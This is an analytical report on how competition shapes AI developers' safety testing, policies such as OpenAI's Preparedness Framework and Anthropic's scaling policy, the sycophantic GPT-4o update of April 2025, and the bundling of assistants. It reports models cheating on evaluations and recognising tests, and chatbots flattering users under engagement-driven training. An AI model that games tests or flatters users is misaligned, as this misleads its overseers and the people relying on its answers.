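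OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies heavily on quick automated tests, which every model it covers goes through. Slower "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, follow if the internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. If a model scores below preset thresholds on the automated tests, the group can decide that no further work is necessary. This saves time when the tests are accurate, but a misleadingly low score could lead the group to skip the slower tests that would have exposed the mistake. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are being tested, which makes low scores less reassuring.

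The test scores in the Raine case illustrate that the length of a test may matter little if it is the wrong test. In a safety document published with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test consisted of a single question, but scored 73.5% in tests with several exchanges. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before launching it.

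At a failure rate of 26.5%, ten independent conversations would have had about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, and a week was more than enough time to run them. The original failure rate could have been lower, because OpenAI may have chosen especially difficult conversations for the later test and had updated GPT-4o since the launch. Still, another five months of testing with single questions might have found nothing. However, a hurried team may fail to think of a better test, and a count of completed tests would not show that.

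### How rivals enter written safety policies

Developers have also written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas must have sufficient safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

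In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added that a rival might release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI could rigorously confirm such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it required. It would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's announcement shortened the policy to "we may adjust our requirements" and listed the conditions in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the shorter wording.

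The reasoning resembles Tan's argument about a shared catastrophe. If a rival's unprotected model already helps anyone who wants to build a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before, because attackers can use the other model. This argument holds only if the two models are about equally useful to an attacker. If OpenAI's model gave better instructions, weakening its safeguards would create a new danger, and the condition about overall risk ought to rule out that change.

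The clause requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but if the rival kept weakening its own, OpenAI could repeatedly do the same while staying slightly more careful. The condition about overall risk is again the main obstacle, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met it. The clause also requires a public acknowledgement, so outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used it.

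A less noticed provision in the framework has no such requirement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other developers' models already create. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance document to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and described the *Preparedness Framework* in it as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

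Anthropic's original safety policy of September 2023 required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

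Anthropic attributes this to a *collective action problem*, in which one developer's restraint achieves little unless the others show restraint too. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a dilemma it expected to face.

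It also gave reasons that have little to do with competition. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for any company alone, since the research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

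Anthropic put more weight on rivals in its statements to the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a safety policy, because the company itself named competition as a cause.

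The current version, in force since July 2026, includes narrower commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In all other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

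Commitments to delay only with a clear lead, or only when everyone else is careful, do not apply in a close race with at least one careless rival. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the greatest danger in this situation, when competition is most intense.

But a promise that a company expects to break may be worth little. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old policy as tying specified safeguards to each level of capability, backed by a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now place no value on any developer's safety promises. Replacing a firm commitment with a more realistic one may therefore make it harder for rivals to trust each other, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that pacing depends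 on what rivals expect of each other.

Anthropic's argument about stopping alone is also open to question. In Gan's model, a company that held back alone made a catastrophe less likely but gave up almost any chance of winning. Anthropic reasonably worries that such a company could no longer contribute to safety research, but nobody has measured how much would be lost.

### Delays and restrictions despite competition

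On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions and values. Amodei attributed the decision to a higher safety standard and denied that any incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

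News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei's own paragraph, reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), concerns pretraining. The difference matters because a developer that starts training late could still release on time by shortening the tests at the end. A delay in training mainly affects the competition to build more capable models, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing ones.

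The delay could still weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It was prepared to extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

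The company's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence against the idea that shareholders always demand speed, because Amodei announced several other measures at the same time, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise may have had little to do with the delay.

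Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day version itself. Some safety researchers remained unconvinced, including several who had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. Nolan reports that some accused the company of pushing the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. In their view, a short delay by a leading developer would not make up for its part in setting the pace of development.

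Developers also hold back finished models. Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public in 2022, and Microsoft and Google limited access to their chatbots when they launched them in 2023. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies described growing fears among employees that some unreleased models were too dangerous ever to release. If those models stay inside the companies, competition for users has not forced their release. But the companies still built them, and an unreleased model can do harm. The breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 began during OpenAI's safety tests.

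Because of such dangers, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should take place during training. Outside evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model for months, so a short deadline before release limits them less. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. This addresses some complaints about testing time, but a company can end such an arrangement if it is voluntary.

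Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own in 2023. The timing makes some influence plausible, but matching a rival's written policy is much easier than matching a six-week delay. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

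### What evidence would show that competition was the cause

Testing may have become shorter for several reasons. Automation saves time, and more frequent releases leave less to examine in each model. Larger tests also cost more, and some are hard to buy. One tester told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A shortage of money or good tests could shorten an evaluation even at a company with no competitors.

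To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare what a developer did with the test plan and release date it had set before learning of a rival's launch. Suppose a company planned 400 hours of red-teaming for each of two similar models. It completed all 400 hours for the first but stopped after 200 for the second, when it heard that a rival would launch the following week. If employees gave the rival's launch as the reason in internal messages, competition would be the most likely cause. If the company had instead moved the release earlier but added staff to complete all 400 hours, it would have sped up its release without reducing its testing.

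Besides testing hours, the records would have to list which kinds of test the company dropped, how much access testers had, and whether they examined the final version of the model. GPT-4o's scores show that hours alone would not be enough. Faults that appeared after release would help show whether the dropped tests mattered, especially if a planned test would have found them.

Release dates are public, but they are weaker evidence. Two companies may launch in the same week because one is reacting to the other, or because both finished training on new chips at about the same time. Better evidence would come from comparing many launches to see whether developers shortened testing after news of a rival's plans, relative to testing of similar models when there was no such news. No developer has published the data for this. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may supply some of it for one launch, because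 the families can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over its internal plans and messages.

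## How competing for returning users changes the product

A developer can finish every planned test and still release a worse product if it chooses between versions by the wrong measure. Companies that compete for users watch their *return rate*, the share of people who come back the next day or week. This short-term measure of retention can influence both how a company trains a model and which version it releases.

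### From a user's rating to a released model

After pretraining, a developer trains a model further to give better answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has the model write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

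The weight given to each signal can determine what the model learns. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If accuracy counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, even though nobody at the company decided that the model should flatter people.

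*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with users when agreement is not warranted. Researchers measure it in different ways, such as agreement with false statements or approval of a user's behaviour in a personal conflict, according to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Users often like sycophantic answers, and participants in the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated them 9% higher in quality than other answers.

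*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' choices became more alike after they talked to a sycophantic chatbot. The size of this effect depended more on how many of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning than on how much it flattered the user. A developer that removes only the flattery may therefore leave the more influential behaviour, arguing for what the user already favours, in place.

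Developers choose between finished versions partly by *A/B testing*, in which they randomly give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. If 10,000 people try each version, and 6,000 users of the old one return the next day compared with 6,150 users of the new one, the new version wins. But the return rate doesn't show whether the extra 150 people came back because the new version solved their problem or because it praised them.

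OpenAI used both methods on GPT-4o. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal article, describes how ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people loved them in anonymous comparisons on LM Arena, a public ranking site. One person who worked on the model called the resulting increase in daily users "a 'wow' bump". Some staff warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

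### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, at the urging of Nick Turley, who later led the product. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered, but by April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success.

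That month, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They had changed how the model learned from user feedback, used its memory of past conversations and drew on newer information. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

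The company's automated tests generally gave good results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in A/B tests preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought it seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

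OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could settle the disagreement between the numbers and its staff's judgement. It went with the numbers and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. ChatGPT told one user that their joke proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. On Tuesday afternoon Altman announced that the reversal was complete for free users, according to Fortune.

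The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it.

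OpenAI's account and the Times report agree on most of what happened, but they differ on several details.

| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Staff concerns before launch | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Evidence in favour of launch | Good test scores and positive signals from trial users | Trial users also returned more often |
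| Cause of the flattery | Several changes combined, including the new feedback signal | Training gave too much weight to conversations that users liked |
| Restored version | "More balanced" | Less extreme, but still sycophantic |

The first difference matters most because, if staff had already identified sycophancy, the company overruled a specific warning rather than a vague feeling. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. OpenAI admits that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and calls the launch "the wrong call". Its account lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure but does not mention return visits as a reason for choosing HH. The Times report is more informative on that point, and four employees supported it.

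In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch and to blocking a release over behavioural faults, even when A/B results look good. That rule would have given the Model Behavior team's objections more force in April, though OpenAI's managers still decide when an objection is serious enough to block a release.

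### What a study of 981 people shows about heavy use

OpenAI already had reason to be cautious about treating return visits as a sign of success. On 21 March 2025, five weeks before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced research on ChatGPT and emotional well-being. In the main experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

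People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the four-week study, spent less time with others, and had higher scores for emotional dependence and compulsive use. These results take account of participants' scores at the start, so they do not simply reflect lonely people choosing to chat more. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used ChatGPT, so other events could explain the link. A break-up during the month, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that did not use ChatGPT, there is no way to tell whether it caused the fall.

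The random assignment gives better evidence about design. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text, so design can increase use. Yet among people who spent equal time, those with the engaging voice scored lower on dependence than those who typed. This counts against the idea that any feature that increases use also harms users. However, because the voice affected how long people talked, people with equal usage may differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced.

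The experiment also covered only moderate use. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while some people in the nearly 50 mental health crises Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The study therefore gave OpenAI a reason to investigate its heaviest users before treating more use as an improvement, but it did not prove that heavy use had harmed them. In its May account of the failed update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release decisions.

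### A safer model meets competitive pressure

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without warning, but restored it for paying subscribers within days.

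OpenAI then made some changes to reduce risk and others to make ChatGPT more appealing. In September it began switching some sensitive conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In October it trained GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. That same month, Altman said the company had reduced the serious mental health risks, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users also gained a choice of personalities.

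In October, Turley also declared a "Code Orange" over growth, the same alarm OpenAI had raised over sycophancy in the spring. He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's messages. A linked memo listed several goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

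Altman declared a "code red" in December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. According to the article reproduced by Low, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI replied that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review. Altman also delayed work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Competition for users thus drew effort away from other products, including some that would have made money from those users.

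OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from the model's supporters had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users could not choose it, so that figure understates its appeal among those who could. Officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

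Users can also object to features that appear designed to keep them talking. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced what its *Model Release Notes* call "teaser-style phrasing", such as ending an answer with "You'll never believe…". The notes do not explain what caused this phrasing. A warmer personality did not solve the company's retention problem either. In April, OpenAI was still struggling with subscriber losses, and ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

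### What the protests reveal about attachment

Users who objected to losing GPT-4o organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

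Losing the choice of model was a separate grievance. Posts that mentioned it were more likely than others to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% compared with 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. OpenAI might therefore have avoided some of this anger by giving notice and keeping the old model available for a while, though that would also have kept people on a model the company considered less safe.

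Few of the posts described moving to a rival, though people who had already left might have had less reason to post. In Lai's explanation, people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o could not take it elsewhere, so they pressured OpenAI instead. This lock-in is strong, but it ties a person to one model rather than to a company, and the company can break the tie by retiring the model.

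The sample came from only 381 accounts, so it cannot show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts covered both GPT-4o's removal and changes made while it was still available, and many users questioned whether its successors were adequate replacements. But Wu also searched for the campaign's hashtag, so the larger sample still leaves out users who accepted the change.

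*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on AI companions supports reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational judgement about lost abilities. Lai's figures suggest this explanation is incomplete, since some people had built their work around the model. Grief is also not limited to ChatGPT users. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on a study that found grief among some users of AI companions after a personality update.

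The attachment also lasted. Eight months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, supporters were still asking the company to publish the model's weights so that others could run it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Publishing the weights would let users keep the model whatever OpenAI decided, but OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw it.

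### Competition or a failure of measurement

The April update was largely an ordinary failure of measurement. OpenAI's rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before launch. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A/B tests could not make up for the missing test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a trial of 10,000. Even if a new version doubled that number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. In any case, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

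Competition may still help explain why OpenAI measured return visits so closely and trusted them over its staff's judgment. A company with no rivals could make the same mistake, though, because it would also want people to return and pay for subscriptions. Neither OpenAI nor the Times report attributes the April release date to a rival's launch. But a company with no rivals would have lost less by delaying HH for a few weeks to build a test for sycophancy.

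The October memo is stronger evidence that competition affected OpenAI. Turley named competitive pressure as the reason to seek more daily users, and by then OpenAI knew that a version people returned to could be harmful. The memo shows that rivals influenced the company's goals, but not that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to meet those goals.

The companion-chatbot company Chai Research had higher engagement as its stated aim. For *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), researchers trained *reward models*, which are programs that score possible replies. Separate models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would ask for a different reply. The researchers tested the models on users for 30 days and tracked how many people came back. The models that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations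 much more than those that predicted requests for another reply. Unlike OpenAI's thumbs-up button, which at least records a user's opinion of an answer, Chai's method rewards whatever keeps someone talking, whether or not they would approve of it on reflection.

Better feedback might not remove the incentive to flatter. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that earns nothing from agreement but wants its AI to appear as reliable as advertised. Users don't know how reliable the AI is on their subject, and they check surprising answers more often than expected ones. If that difference is large enough, the company's best policy always includes some sycophancy, because users are less likely to check an answer that matches what they believe. If users checked all answers equally often, the company's best policy would be to exaggerate, pushing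 answers away from users' beliefs.

This incentive exists even without a rival. But in the model, a company that advertises high enough reliability does best by being sycophantic across the whole range of answers where surprise leads users to check more. Competition could therefore encourage sycophancy, even at a company that ignores return visits, if it pushes developers to promise more reliability than their AI models have.

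## How AI tools become the default, and what is known when they do

ChatGPT's first users had to find a website and open an account. Developers have since put assistants inside products people already have, so someone may now start using AI because it came with a phone, appeared in a word processor or was free for a year. These routes can bring a tool to millions of people quickly, but they can also remove the point at which a buyer would ask for evidence that it works.

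### Assistants that come with phones and office software

Google pays Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, described the terms in April 2025 while testifying in the US government's monopoly case over Google's search engine. The payments had begun that January under a contract of at least two years. Google agreed to pay Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of Gemini's advertising revenue. In September the court barred Google from making such contracts exclusive but let it keep paying for placement, and in December the court limited default agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

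Google is also changing the assistant on phones that people already own. In March 2025 it announced that Gemini would replace the older Google Assistant on most phones by the end of the year, then extended the transition into 2026. Few owners had asked for Gemini or chosen the older assistant.

In January 2025, Google added Gemini to Workspace, its package of email, documents and video calls for businesses. Until then, a firm on the Business Standard plan paid $12 a month for each employee and could add Gemini for another $20. After the change, the plan cost $14 and included Gemini. For a firm with 500 employees, Gemini now added $12,000 a year to the bill instead of $120,000.

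The change saved a lot of money for firms that wanted Gemini, but it also affected how firms decide whether to adopt it. A manager who asks for $120,000 has to explain what it is for, and a colleague may ask about accuracy or privacy. When firms get the bundled version by default, those questions may never come up.

In Australia, on 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, the home subscriptions that include Word and Excel. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan. Existing subscribers would pay the new price from their next renewal. Microsoft extended the change to the rest of the world in January 2025.

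The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the company told about 2.7 million customers on automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. A third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, appeared only after customers selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. If all 2.7 million renewed at the higher price, they would pay between A$108 million and A$135 million more each year.

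Microsoft later told customers they could switch to the Classic plan and receive a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The ACCC is also seeking penalties, and must prove that Microsoft misled people. The lawyers Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung describe the case as one about marketing and pricing, so a ruling against Microsoft might not stop it from bundling Copilot, provided it told customers about the alternative.

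A company with more products has more places to put an assistant. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products, many of which steer people towards the company's own services. All the major developers have released personal agents since mid-2026, and Colville expects those with an existing email service, browser or operating system to have an advantage that others cannot match. Apple is a partial counterexample in the same article, because it controls the iPhone but has struggled for years to make its assistant, Siri, work well.

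### Keeping rival assistants off WhatsApp

A company can also make its assistant the default by removing competing assistants from a platform it owns. Ribera (2026) says in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that, until January 2026, people could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns. On 15 October 2025, Meta had introduced a policy that banned general-purpose assistants other than its own from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025.

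Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp on 4 March 2026 but charged them a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that the Commission can issue such an order before finishing an investigation if waiting might allow serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current regulation.

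Meta said it would appeal the order. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their chatbots strained its systems, but the Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

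The ban made Meta AI the only assistant available inside WhatsApp, though users could still open the ChatGPT app on the same phone. The Commission acted because of the damage this might do, before seeing how many people changed assistants.

### Free years and one-dollar licences

In India, three AI companies gave away paid subscriptions within a few months of each other. Perplexity, an AI search company, worked with the mobile operator Airtel, and Google worked with Airtel's competitor Jio. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper version of its main subscription. The table combines details from TelecomTalk's *Airtel Perplexity Pro Offer Ends in Jan 2026*, Bordoloi's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (2025), and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

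| Subscription | When the offer opened | Free period | When the first free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro, through Airtel | 17 July 2025 (closed 17 January 2026) | 12 months | July 2026 |
| Google AI Pro, through Jio | October 2025 | 18 months | Spring 2027 |
| ChatGPT Go | 4 November 2025 | 12 months | 4 November 2026 |

After the free year, ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month unless the subscriber cancels. The offer is therefore an extreme version of the low introductory price in Farrell and Klemperer's model. Suppose, hypothetically, that each subscriber costs OpenAI ₹50 a month to serve. The free year would then cost ₹600 per subscriber, and each person who paid for the following year would bring in ₹4,188 after costs. OpenAI would recover the cost of the free year within that second year if about one subscriber in seven kept paying. Even the lowest retention that Egan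 and colleagues found among American consumers, 20%, would be enough, although those consumers had chosen to pay in the first place.

Some renewals will come from people who forgot to cancel. Padmanabhan (2026), in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file*, reports that Perplexity began requiring a payment card partway through its free year, which angered users who had expected twelve months without conditions. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, describes how OpenAI reportedly tried to keep some users who were cancelling ChatGPT Go by offering them three months at ₹99 a month, after they had complained about the price and named Gemini as their alternative. The number of paying subscribers in early 2027 will therefore be a poor measure of how many people want the product, and the number who still use it every week would be a better one.

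Governments have received similar offers. On 6 August 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for one year. Anthropic made a $1 offer six days later, and Google followed that month with a price of 47 cents. At these prices, the developers were plainly competing for something other than first-year revenue. By the time OpenAI's original term ended in August 2026, an agency could have spent a year writing procedures around ChatGPT and training its staff to use it, which would make it hard to leave whatever the next price was.

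### How far defaults and free access change what people do

The clearest experimental evidence on defaults comes from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott and colleagues tried three ways of moving Google users to Microsoft's Bing. Requiring people to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so most of them preferred Google or believed they did. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many people never changed it back.

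These results suggest that a default keeps people who don't care enough to change a setting and introduces others to a product they turn out to like. A new assistant on a phone could gain users in both ways. But talking to an assistant takes more effort than typing into a search box that is already there, so people may find an unwanted assistant easier to ignore than an unwanted search engine.

Zou's survey is consistent with this, because only about a third of recent Gemini users used it as their main AI tool. Google's distribution may explain why so many people had tried Gemini, but most of them preferred something else.

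Free access can also have little effect on use. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a hospital trial in which researchers randomly offered patients a free chatbot before their appointments. Patients used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to try it.

Such a low rate also makes effects harder to measure. Suppose a chatbot improved its users' understanding of their illness by 10 points. The average gain among everyone offered it would be 1.7 points. Researchers can recover the 10-point figure by dividing the average gain by the share who used the chatbot, provided the offer had no effect on those who didn't use it. A small average effect can therefore mean that a tool does little, or that it does a lot for the few people who use it.

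People do not always keep using an AI tool after a study or offer ends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to talk to a companion chatbot with others assigned to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game group said they had continued at some point, compared with 22% of the chatbot group. Only 6 of the 65 chatbot users who answered were still using it. The participants had not sought out a companion, so they may have been less attached to it than people who sign up themselves.

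An assistant built into an existing service can reach people who would not have gone looking for AI. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) examined 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. Older people and women were the most likely to adopt its assistant, whereas younger people and men have often led the adoption of general-purpose AI tools. The best predictor of adoption was how heavily someone already used Ctrip. Heavy users may like the platform more, or they may see the assistant's button more often. The paper suggests randomly varying where the button appears, which would separate the two explanations.

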